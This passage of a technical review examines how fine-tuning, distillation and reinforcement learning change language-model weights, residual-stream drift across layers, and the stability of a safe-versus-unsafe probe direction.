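The experiment shows that training W_O along with the embeddings and output head is enough to learn most of this task. No run trained a different matrix in place of W_O, such as W_V or part of the MLP, so the experiment doesn't show whether another matrix would work as well. Training all the parameters gave a clearly better score on GPQA Diamond. The results at 14 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

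Shao and Wu also zeroed one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. With W_O zeroed, attention writes nothing in those layers, but the model still produced sensible conversation. It produced nonsense when either W_Q or W_K was zeroed. Zeroing either one flattens the attention scores, apart from any remaining effect of biases, so the heads write badly mixed averages into the stream. Writing these averages seems to do more damage than writing nothing. The comparison is based on one reported conversation, though they saw similar patterns in others.

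### Matched rotations in the weights

Besides the strengths, He and Cao compared the directions in U and V. In post-training, a matrix's input directions and output directions appeared to undergo almost the same rotation Q:

W' ≈ α (UQ) Σ (VQ)ᵀ,

where α is the common scaling factor. To see whether the match matters, they took the attention matrices of a fine-tuned model and put back the base model's output directions, while keeping the new input directions. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four benchmarks. They then applied the rotation of the input directions to the output directions as well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.5% after this repair, compared with 85.1% originally. On the broader MMLU test it recovered less fully, to 41% from 48%.

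He and Cao conclude that the rotation encodes the core of what post-training teaches. There is a simpler explanation. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the directions that belong to them by a large angle. Take the matrix

[1.001, 0; 0, 0.999],

where the semicolon separates its rows, and replace both zeros by 0.001. This changes the matrix by 0.1%, but the input and output directions both rotate by 22.5°. The two rotations match, so they nearly cancel, and the matrix still maps almost every input to its old output. Combining the new input directions with the old output directions breaks the match and turns every output by about 22.5°.

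A collapse after unmatching is therefore what one would expect even if fine-tuning had barely changed the matrix. Zhu and colleagues use a theorem that makes the condition precise. The sine of the angle by which the top k singular directions turn, as a group, is at most

‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1}),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which the change can stretch a vector. A wide gap between neighbouring singular values keeps the group in place, and a narrow one permits a large rotation. This fits He and Cao's observation that the directions with the largest singular values rotate least, provided that the gaps are widest there.

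The rotation of a matrix's singular vectors is thus a poor guide to the rotation of a concept direction. The singular vectors can rotate a lot while the write hardly changes, and in the earlier example, enlarging W_O by 40% changed the write without rotating them. Measuring change against the old singular directions avoids part of this problem. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* does this during training by penalizing any change in U_kᵀ W V_k, where U_k and V_k hold the base model's top k singular directions. The most direct measure of drift is still ΔW_O z on real text.

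### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

He and Cao also examined three models trained with reinforcement learning. The singular values in these models scaled even more evenly than in the supervised models, and the rotations matched. He and Cao infer that the two kinds of training affect the parameters in essentially the same way.

The rule describes the form of a change but not its size, so that conclusion doesn't follow. An unchanged matrix fits the rule perfectly, with α = 1 and no rotation. A much smaller change would produce the very even results seen for reinforcement learning.

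Zhu and colleagues measured how far training rotated the leading singular directions of the weights, and the relative change in the singular values. In one comparison, they used models with similar mathematics scores that had been trained from Qwen3-14B-Base with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rotated the directions only slightly and left the singular values almost the same, whereas supervised training changed both much more. The result was the same for models trained as agents with reinforcement learning, where the example layer was an output projection, and for models trained on human preferences with DPO and a related method.

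Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. In the MLP matrix they plot, the angles for the two stages coincide, rising from 25–30° to 90°. Reinforcement learning began from the supervised checkpoint, so if both curves show rotation relative to the original model, the second includes rotation from supervised training.

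The angles are also suspiciously large. Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors, so for a matrix of the size Llama-3.2-11B uses there, the output directions span 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would give angles from about 25° to 90°, almost exactly the reported range. A fine-tuned matrix should resemble its original far more closely, so the overlap of the curves is weak evidence that the two kinds of training have similar effects.

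Supervised distillation and reinforcement learning probably affect W_O very differently in practice. Distillation enlarged it by about 40% in DeepSeek's models, while reinforcement learning left its singular values nearly unchanged in Zhu and colleagues' examples. But even a small ΔW_O can write a visible offset if it acts on a large constant part of z.

### Offsets in narrowly fine-tuned models

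Offsets of this kind appear in the activations of models trained on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained on false facts about baking and others on risky financial advice. The researchers measured the average change in activations on unrelated text and identified the tokens most strongly associated with it. At the best position, the average share of the top 20 tokens that related to the training subject ranged from 20% to 80% across combinations of model and training type.

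An AI agent also received the results and was asked to work out what each model had been trained on. It found at least the broad subject in 91% of cases when it had the results and five questions to the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no results.

To test whether the offset does anything, they ran the base and fine-tuned models side by side. Let P be the projection onto the line through the average drift. They replaced the fine-tuned activations x' with

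P x + (I − P) x',

which gives the component along that line its base value. Predictions of the training data became worse in all three models tested. On unrelated text, they improved for the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma the effect on unrelated text was small and no larger than that of control directions. The researchers suspect overfitting: every training document shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject.

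The replacement removes all drift along the line, including any part that varies with the input, so it doesn't isolate the constant part. It also doesn't identify which weights are responsible. Any attention or MLP write up to the middle layer can cause an offset there, so W_O is only one possible source.

Broader training left weaker traces. Adding just one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. Training on a broader domain left a partial trace, and chat training left little or no detectable trace. When the researchers compared a narrowly trained chat model with the original base model, the agent still identified the subject about as well, even though the drift then included all of the chat training.

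### How much a constant vector can do

Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA additions for 18 models on 17 question-answering and classification tasks and 9 behaviors, such as answering in a given language. At each layer, they split the drift at the last input token into a constant part, its average over inputs, and a remainder that varied with the input. On the tasks, the constant part accounted for 83% of the mean squared drift with LoRA and 81% when they trained all the weights.

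Most of this concentration comes from the inputs to the matrices. Even LoRA additions with random weights produced drift that pointed largely the same way for every input, with a mean cosine of 0.84 to the average drift. After training, the cosine was 0.91. Because the activations have a large shared part, as in the example with a constant part of length 10, almost any change to the weights adds close to the same offset for every input.

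Concept directions could also rotate with a share of 83%, because the varying part of the drift is typically still 45% as long as the offset. Whether that part turns a particular concept direction depends on how much it differs between the two classes, which Gröger and colleagues didn't measure.

Replacing each LoRA output with its average, so that each matrix added the same vector for every input, kept 85% of the improvement on the tasks. Subtracting the average kept 61%, and two other ways of removing it kept 84% and 75%. Either the average or the part that varies with the input can therefore produce most of the improvement without the other. The average mattered more for traits such as the language of the answer, where it alone kept 88% of the improvement and subtracting it left 33%. The average alone did worst, at 74%, on two arbitrary codes that the models could learn only from the training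 data.

They then trained constant vectors from the start, using a "shift adapter" that adds one vector at the end of each layer, the same for every token and input. Across the 17 tasks, it averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models. Fine-tuning all the weights with the same training protocol reached 71.8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 parameters, about a two-hundredth of LoRA's 9.2 million.

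Weights that write the same vector for every input can therefore still cause large changes in behavior, because the frozen layers after the shift can respond differently to different inputs. This is how a constant vector can improve answers to many different questions.

The vector still works when its direction is somewhat off. On the nine behaviors, a trained shift kept at least 90% of its effect when rotated by up to 34°. That limit fell to 13° when the rotation was towards the shift for another trait. Its length had to stay between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained value. Vectors taken from activations did much worse than trained ones. The best of three such methods, including the difference of class means, produced the desired behavior at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.68 for the shift adapter. A concept direction that separates two classes well may therefore be a poor steering vector.

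A change to W_O can't quite reproduce the effect of a shift adapter, because attention writes before the MLP and the adapter acts after it. If the change adds a constant vector, the MLP in the same layer reads the shifted stream and may respond to the shift differently for each input. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a layer with RMSNorm and an MLP whose output isn't constant, no change to attention can add the same non-zero vector at the end of the layer for every possible input.

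The proof multiplies the whole input by an ever larger number. Normalization removes this factor, so attention writes the same vectors as before, but they become negligible next to the stream and the MLP stops responding to the change. Attention must then supply the entire constant vector, and that vector must not affect the MLP's output for any input, which is possible only if the MLP's output is constant. The proof covers activations that no real text would produce, so the drift at the end of a layer may still be close to an offset. How close depends on the length of the added vector relative to the stream and on how strongly the MLP reacts to it.

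## How local changes add up or die out across depth

A new gain, query-key matrix or output projection changes what one sublayer writes to the residual stream. Later sublayers take the altered stream as input, and their outputs can enlarge the original error or cancel it.

### A recursion for the drift

Write g_l(x) = f_l(Norm(x)) for everything that sublayer l computes from the stream, and g'_l for the same sublayer after fine-tuning. The two models follow

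x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l) and x'_{l+1} = x'_l + g'_l(x'_l).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

δ_{l+1} = δ_l + [g_l(x'_l) − g_l(x_l)] + [g'_l(x'_l) − g_l(x'_l)].

The first bracket is the old sublayer's response to its altered input. For small drift it is approximately J_l δ_l, where J_l is the matrix of derivatives of g_l at x_l. The second bracket is the effect of the new weights. Evaluating it at x_l instead of x'_l changes it only by a product of two small quantities, so let ε_l = g'_l(x_l) − g_l(x_l). To first order,

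δ_{l+1} = (I + J_l)δ_l + ε_l.

The identity matrix I represents the residual path, which carries the drift forward unchanged. Attention sublayers also read earlier tokens, so for these sublayers x_l and δ_l each combine the vectors for all tokens into one long vector.

If the token embeddings are the same in both models, the drift starts at zero. Applying the recursion up to depth L then gives

δ_L = Σ_l T_l ε_l, with T_l = (I + J_{L−1}) ⋯ (I + J_{l+1}),

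and the squared length of the drift is

‖δ_L‖² = Σ_l ‖T_l ε_l‖² + 2 Σ_{l<m} (T_l ε_l)·(T_m ε_m).

Whether the errors add up or die out depends on how large each one is, whether later layers lengthen or shorten it, and whether the errors point the same way at depth L. If they point in unrelated directions, the second sum is close to zero.

Gradient training gives some reason to expect the errors from different sublayers to align. Let p be the gradient of the loss on one training text with respect to the final stream. The gradient at the output of sublayer l is then T_lᵀp. If a training step of size η could move each sublayer's output directly along its negative gradient, it would produce the error ε_l = −η T_lᵀp, which reaches the final stream as −η T_l T_lᵀp. The dot product of this with −p is η‖T_lᵀp‖², which is never negative, so all the sublayers push the final stream partly in the direction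 −p. The same holds for a small gradient step on the weights if the model is tested on the text it was trained on. Across many texts the pushes can cancel, and Adam and rounding change the step further.

### What normalization does to drift

J_l contains the derivative of the normalization. A small change δ in x changes the output of RMSNorm, before the gain, by

(√d / ‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²) δ.

The bracket removes the component of δ along x, which changes only the stream's length. The factor in front divides what remains by the stream's length, so a drift of a given size has a tenth of the effect on a sublayer's input if the stream is ten times as long.

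Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) use this derivative in *Chaos in reason* to explain how trained models stay stable. They computed the derivatives of each part of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found that, in every layer, both attention and the MLP can stretch some perturbations of their inputs. Normalization counteracts this stretching. But the residual path preserves the component along x that normalization removes, so drift in that direction remains in the stream.

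### A worked example

Suppose a model has 64 sublayers, as Llama-3.1-8B does, and each writes a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. Without the embedding, the final stream has length √64 = 8. Now suppose fine-tuning adds to each write an error of length 0.01 that is perpendicular to the stream.

If the errors are perpendicular to one another and later layers don't respond to them, the total drift is √64 × 0.01 = 0.08, which turns the stream by about 0.6°. If all the errors point the same way, the drift is 0.64 and the angle is 4.6°. If each later sublayer also enlarges the aligned drift by 2%, the total becomes

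0.01 × (1.02⁶⁴ − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 1.28,

and the stream turns by about 9°.

| Change in existing drift at each sublayer | Unaligned errors | Aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.2° | 0.7° |
| Shrinks by 2% | 0.3° | 2.6° |
| Stays the same | 0.6° | 4.6° |
| Grows by 2% | 1.2° | 9.1° |

These numbers are illustrative. In a real model, errors differ in size between layers and are partly aligned, and a sublayer can amplify one direction while shrinking another.

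The example also shows how the angle should change with depth. After l sublayers the stream has length √l. If later layers neither enlarge nor shrink the errors, unaligned errors add up to 0.01√l, so the angle is 0.6° at every depth. Aligned errors add up to 0.01l, so the angle grows from 2.3° after 16 sublayers to 4.6° after 64. An angle that rises with depth therefore suggests alignment, amplification or larger errors in the later layers, but the angle alone doesn't show which.

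Turning the stream is also different from turning a concept direction, which moves only if the drift differs between the two classes. Let D_l be that difference, and treat each class as a single typical prompt. Subtracting one class's recursion from the other's gives

D_{l+1} = (I + J̄_l)D_l + ΔJ_l δ̄_l + Δε_l.

Here J̄_l and δ̄_l are the averages of the two classes' responses and drifts, ΔJ_l is the difference between their responses, and Δε_l is the difference between their errors. The middle term matters even if every weight change adds the same offset to both classes. Such an offset doesn't rotate a concept direction where it enters the stream, but it can rotate one later if the two classes respond to it differently. For example, if harmful prompts have residual stream vectors with larger norms than harmless ones, normalization alone scales the same offset down more in the harmful prompts.

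### Following one perturbation through the layers

Jaca and colleagues slightly altered one token's embedding and measured the distance between the altered and original residual streams at each layer. The distance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the model and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

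On the plateau, the distance was proportional to the size of the original change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007 (exact proportionality would give 1). This supports the first-order recursion for small drift. For the smallest changes, the distance stopped falling at about 0.0005, which matches the spacing of the 16-bit numbers in the computation. In a comparison of two models at the same precision, rounding in the activations hides any drift below a similar level.

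The residual path alone can't shorten a perturbation, so the shrinkage in the last layers means that some sublayers wrote vectors that partly cancelled the perturbation. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model is settling on a next token at that point, but they didn't test this.

Larger perturbations in a chosen direction seem to fade sooner. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with the unmodified stream. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

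The returning cosine is weak evidence that the model removed the vector. If a perpendicular vector of length 1 stays in a stream that grows from length 2 to length 20, the angle falls from 27° to 3° although nothing has cancelled the vector. The decaying component is better evidence because only later writes can reduce it, but it measures just one direction. Sublayers that respond to the vector may write in other directions, so the total drift can grow while this component shrinks. That may be why the results look different from those of Jaca and colleagues, who measured the whole distance.

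The vector's effect on the answer increased as the vector faded. In a related test, Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. When they applied the logit lens to the last token's stream, the correct answer ranked first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Attention had evidently carried information about the added vector to the last token.

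In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted parts of a prompt, then restored the original activations one token at a time to see which ones affected the answer. In a small attention-only model with ten layers, restoring a corrupted token at the first layer had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted tokens had more effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift. Drift at the last token may therefore have started at other tokens, which a recursion that follows only one token would leave out.

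### How far the first-order recursion holds

Garg and Beck also measured when a linear prediction becomes inaccurate. At a given layer, they moved the clean activation part or all of the way towards the corrupted one and compared the resulting change in the answer's logit with the first-order prediction. The prediction was close when they moved the activation a quarter of the way. At the full distance, it was still fairly good for prompts that the model answered correctly despite the corruption, but the error was several times larger for prompts that it got wrong. The errors also increased with depth.

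The recursion should therefore work best when drift is small, as it seems to be after reinforcement learning. Distillation that enlarges an output projection by 40% is a much larger change, so the neglected terms may matter.

### Later writes weigh less

The length of the residual stream vector affects how large an angle an error produces and how later layers respond. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured that length in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the sublayers' writes grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's write stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

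If fine-tuning changes every write by 1% of its length, errors in most of the second half of the layers turn the stream less than errors in the first half. An error from the first half also passes through more layers that can respond to it. To measure how strongly later layers respond, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the writes of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these writes considerably, but skipping one in the second half had little effect. Except for a few layers at the top, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens.

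The late layers still matter for the output. Skipping one changed the next-token probabilities about as much as skipping an early one, so a change in a late layer can alter behavior without much further amplification. However, removing a whole layer is far more drastic than a typical weight change, and the measure was the largest effect found across tokens and prompts, which is a poor guide to typical effects.

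### Why injected vectors don't settle the matter

A model can largely recover from an injected vector and still show lasting drift after fine-tuning, because the vector enters the stream once while fine-tuned weights add a new error at every sublayer. Suppose each sublayer shrinks existing drift by 10%. A vector injected at the first of 64 sublayers then loses 99.9% of its length by the end. But if every sublayer also adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the drift levels off at 0.1, where each sublayer removes as much drift as it adds.

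Injection studies and fine-tuning also change activations in different directions. Jaca and colleagues chose directions without regard to any task, and Hahami and colleagues used concept vectors, while training selects changes that affect the output. Injection studies also don't change the weights of later layers. In a fine-tuned model, the layers that would cancel an error may have changed as well as the layer that causes it.

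Perturbing the weights themselves comes closer to fine-tuning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant-Layer ZO*, applied random changes of the same scale to one layer of LLaMA2-7B at a time and measured how much the loss changed on three tasks. Changing most layers had little effect, but changing layer 1 had a strong effect. Layer 1 is the first layer where a few activations grow to more than 1,000 times the average.

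They attribute this to the residual stream, which carries the disturbance through all the remaining layers, where it can accumulate. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because they measured the loss and not the drift across the layers in between. Layer 30 also had a noticeable effect, although hardly any layers follow it. The outliers are another possible explanation. Changing the layer that creates them also changes the length that later norms divide by, which could affect many sublayers even if none of them amplifies the change.

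Layer 1 also stood out when Yu and colleagues trained the model with zeroth-order optimization, which tries random weight changes and tracks the loss. Training that layer alone gave an average score of 72.4 on nine tasks, compared with 71.9 for training every layer. With ordinary gradients, most layers could improve the scores and none dominated. A layer's sensitivity to random changes is therefore a poor guide to where ordinary fine-tuning acts.

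### How the effects of tuning vary with depth

Comparisons of released models measure the combined effect of every error and every response. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. He gave the models 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion at every layer from the average activations. At each layer, he calculated the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors and correlated the base model's cosines with the tuned model's. The table shows one minus this correlation, averaged over each third of the layers.

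| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| Gemma 2 27B without its last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |

The change rises with depth at every model size, but at 27B the late rise comes entirely from the last two layers. The change is 0.0056 at layer 43, 0.0882 at layer 44 and 0.1755 at layer 45. Without those last two layers, the late third of the layers changes less than the early third.

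Even the jump at the end probably comes mainly from how the last layers process the stream, so it may not be drift that built up through the layers. The two models are close at layer 43 and then separate. In the base 27B model, the pattern of emotions at the last layer differs from the pattern in the layers before it, but in the tuned model it barely changes.

Hollowell also measured how tuning changed the cosine between each emotion's vector and the activations on 500 neutral dialogues. This shift didn't grow steadily with depth at any size. The emotions that shifted most in the early layers were mostly not the ones that shifted most in the late layers. The correlation between the two groups of layers was between −0.09 and 0.14, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 within a group. If later layers only carried the early shifts forward, the early and late shifts should be more alike.

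The emotion study can't detect a rotation shared by all 171 vectors. If tuning turned them all together by 30°, every cosine between them would stay the same. The small values in the table mean that the vectors kept their positions relative to one another, but they may still have turned together.

The result of a comparison also depends on the text used. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) tested whether the same texts have the most similar activations in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The two versions matched well at all depths on ordinary web text. On prompts that test instruction following, they matched much less well in the later layers, so a study that used only web text would have missed most of the change.

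Other comparisons also find the largest changes in the last layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one model's similarity to its base model fell sharply from layer 56 onwards, reaching about 0.94 at the last layer. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, and reports that fine-tuning changed the final third of the layers while the early and middle ones stayed nearly the same. One version outputs discrete tokens and the other continuous movements, so the late layers had to produce a new kind of output. If changes had accumulated steadily across depth, they would have been visible in earlier layers.

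The evidence for reinforcement learning is mixed. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO to use tools. The similarity between its activations and the original model's fell smoothly with depth, both in the residual stream and in the separate outputs of attention and the MLPs. The paper suggests that each sublayer passes on the drift it receives, but small new errors in every layer would produce a similar curve.

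*PRISM* (2026) reports almost no change from reinforcement learning in Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H. The similarity stayed above 0.998 at every layer, on encyclopedia articles, web text and mathematics problems. The models had first gone through mid-training, a further round of training on selected data. Mid-training had a larger effect, and its pattern across layers differed in each model. On mathematics problems, the largest change in Granite was at the output layer, while in Nemotron-H it was spread over the later middle layers.

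Both works on reinforcement learning measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Adding a constant offset, multiplying all activations by one factor or rotating the whole space leaves linear CKA unchanged, so a value of 0.998 doesn't rule out such drift. The nearly identical activations in Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning checkpoints make a large rotation unlikely there, and they support the same conclusion as PRISM.

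### Self-repair by later layers

Later layers can also compensate for a change. Researchers found this through ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with the output from another text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and recorded the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

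In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the leading token's logit more than it had before. Late MLPs normally lower this logit, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that supported the token was ablated. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In the recursion, such a response is a negative J_l. If later sublayers respond to a drift δ by writing −0.7δ, 0.3δ remains. A fine-tuning error along the same direction would shrink by the same proportion if small changes also trigger the response.

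Whether later components counteract small changes as they do ablations depends on the mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a later component constantly opposes what an earlier one writes, even in the intact model, and that ablating the earlier one only removes this opposition. If so, the later component should counteract a 1% change as readily as a complete removal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the idea that opposition is common, since it reports corrections between layers on nearly all tokens without any ablation.

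*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), by contrast, concerns backup components that have no visible effect until others are removed. It proves that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish backups from irrelevant components, and it tests a method for finding backups in eight models. A backup that activates only when another component fails may not correct a small error. Both mechanisms probably exist, but only constant opposition between components would reliably reduce the drift from small weight changes.

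Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads instead of whole layers. They tested several families of models on ordinary text and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes later layers overcorrected, so the right token ended up with a higher logit than before the replacement.

Part of the repair came from the final normalization alone. Let S be the stream's scale before the ablation, S' the scale after it, and ΔDE the direct change in the correct token's logit from replacing the head. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

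(S/S' − 1) logit + (S/S') ΔDE.

Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so S/S', the ratio of the normalization scale before removal to the scale after, is greater than 1 and normalization enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough because the repair is so noisy.

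This mechanism offers little protection against drift. A small error perpendicular to the stream barely changes the stream's length. An error 1% as long as the stream lengthens it by 0.005%, while the stream in the example shortens by about 2%. If fine-tuning enlarges the writes, as in the distilled models with larger output projections, the stream may grow, which would reverse the effect. The final normalization multiplies the whole stream by one number, so it can restore a logit but can't rotate any direction back.

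Even the active kinds of repair are limited evidence about concept directions, because these experiments measured logits. Later layers can restore the right answer by writing along that token's output direction while leaving the rest of the drift in the stream. Unlike ablation, fine-tuning also adjusts the weights based on the resulting loss. If later layers cancel a change that would lower the training loss, further steps can enlarge the change or weaken the layers that cancel it.

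## Whether concept directions in later layers move, and how to find the cause

Logits can recover while a concept direction stays displaced, so the direction has to be measured directly. Tsatsos measured it in four base models and two successors of each: the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it and the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. For each base model and successor, he computed the angle between the two models' directions from safe to unsafe prompts. He also took a probe trained on the base model and applied it unchanged to the successor.

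| Base model | Base AUC | Distilled: rotation | AUC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The concept direction moves at every layer of every network, but the angle of rotation doesn't predict how the probe's AUC changes. In all the distilled models, the direction rotated by more than 30° and the AUC hardly changed. The largest change in AUC was an improvement, and it came with one of the smallest rotations.

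Tsatsos measured the AUC figures on kinds of prompt that the probe had not seen. He merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping prompts with the same alarming words together, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, in rotation. Any two rounds share six training groups, so his error margins are too narrow, yet they still include an AUC loss of up to 0.045. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful, the changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

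The probe may survive partly because it relies on the wording of the prompts. A classifier given only the text scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. A successor receives the same words as its base model, so a probe that relies partly on wording should survive most fine-tuning. A probe for a concept with fewer verbal cues might survive less well. Tsatsos also gave the chat models plain prompts without their chat template, and the direction may rotate by a different amount in normal use.

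### Unrelated directions rotate as well

For comparison, Tsatsos built 38 directions from the same prompts using labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, one for each possible division. The other three depended on whether a prompt started with "How", contained a capitalized word after its first word, or was longer than the median.

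These directions rotated about as much as the safety direction under distillation. The safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three of the four model families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The differences were about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

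In the distilled models, the cause is therefore unlikely to be specific to safety. Whatever rotated the safety direction seems to have rotated most other directions too, as a broad change in what the layers write to the residual stream would.

### Why the probe keeps more than the angle predicts

For equal round clouds, the probe should keep a share cos θ of the successor's class separation. To test this, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation d', the distance between the two classes' mean scores divided by their common spread. For normally distributed scores,

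AUC = Φ(d' / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the transferred probe's AUC of 0.875 gives a d' of 1.63. A probe trained on the successor itself reaches 0.881, or 1.67. The old probe thus keeps about 98% of the separation, although the cosine of its 34.9° rotation is only 0.82. A loss of that size would have lowered its AUC to about 0.83.

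Across the four distilled models, the probe kept 88% to 98% of the best separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read. Suppose fine-tuning adds a perpendicular component 0.6 times as long as r, turning the direction by 31°. A probe along the old r still measures the same distance between the classes, so whether it has lost anything depends on what a new probe could gain from the added component. If the prompts within each class spread equally along r and the added component, the old probe keeps 86% of the best separation, as cos θ predicts. If they spread three times as widely along the added component, that component is too noisy to help much, and the old probe keeps 98%.

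The excess may also arise because the successor's own probe has to learn thousands of weights from about 400 prompts. That probe probably falls short of the best separation, which makes the old probe look better by comparison. The statistical evidence for the excess is also weak. It comes from four distilled models (p = 0.035), and in the instruction-tuned models the share kept ranged from 7 percentage points below the prediction to 8 above.

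### Coordinates that distort the angle

A poor choice of scale for the coordinates can hide a rotation or invent one.

Suppose the class means of the raw activations differ by 0.05 on each of 4,095 ordinary coordinates and by 10 on one outlier coordinate. If fine-tuning rotates the ordinary part by 35° and leaves the outlier unchanged, the raw angle is only 10.5°, because the outlier accounts for 91% of the squared length. If the outlier's difference happens to be 2 in the successor, the same rotation of the ordinary part gives a raw angle of 44°. Tsatsos saw this kind of instability between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, where the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group of prompts he held out.

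Dividing each model's activations by that model's own standard deviations causes a different error. Suppose fine-tuning leaves both class means in place but doubles the standard deviation of half the coordinates. The division then halves those entries in the fine-tuned model's direction relative to the original model's, so a direction spread evenly across the coordinates appears to turn by 18° even though it hasn't moved. The division can also hide a real change. If fine-tuning doubles one coordinate for every prompt, the direction in the residual stream turns, but dividing by the doubled standard deviation cancels the change.

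Tsatsos avoids both problems by using the base model's deviations to scale both models. Scaling each model by its own deviations would have made little difference in his case. It changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used and 0.025 at any layer.

Apparent drift can also come from how software records the stream. Hugging Face's code for Qwen2 and Llama models returns the raw stream after every layer except the last. It records the last layer's output after the final norm, so a change in the final gain looks like drift there. Only one of Tsatsos's 32 choices of layer fell on that entry. If drift jumps only at the last layer, it should be measured again using that layer's output before the norm, which removes the problem.

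### What the reinforcement-learning checkpoints can show

The nearly identical activations in Tsatsos's preliminary run (cosines of 0.9998 or higher) came from one reinforcement-learning checkpoint per base model, taken from the public SimpleRL-Zoo collection. These activations had moved by 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. The safety direction rotated by at most 2.6° (a cosine of at least 0.999), and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002.

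These runs therefore barely moved the direction. They don't test whether a probe survives reinforcement learning that does move the activations, so Tsatsos left them out of his main results. He also kept fewer records of this run, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B he doesn't know which of three released checkpoints he used.

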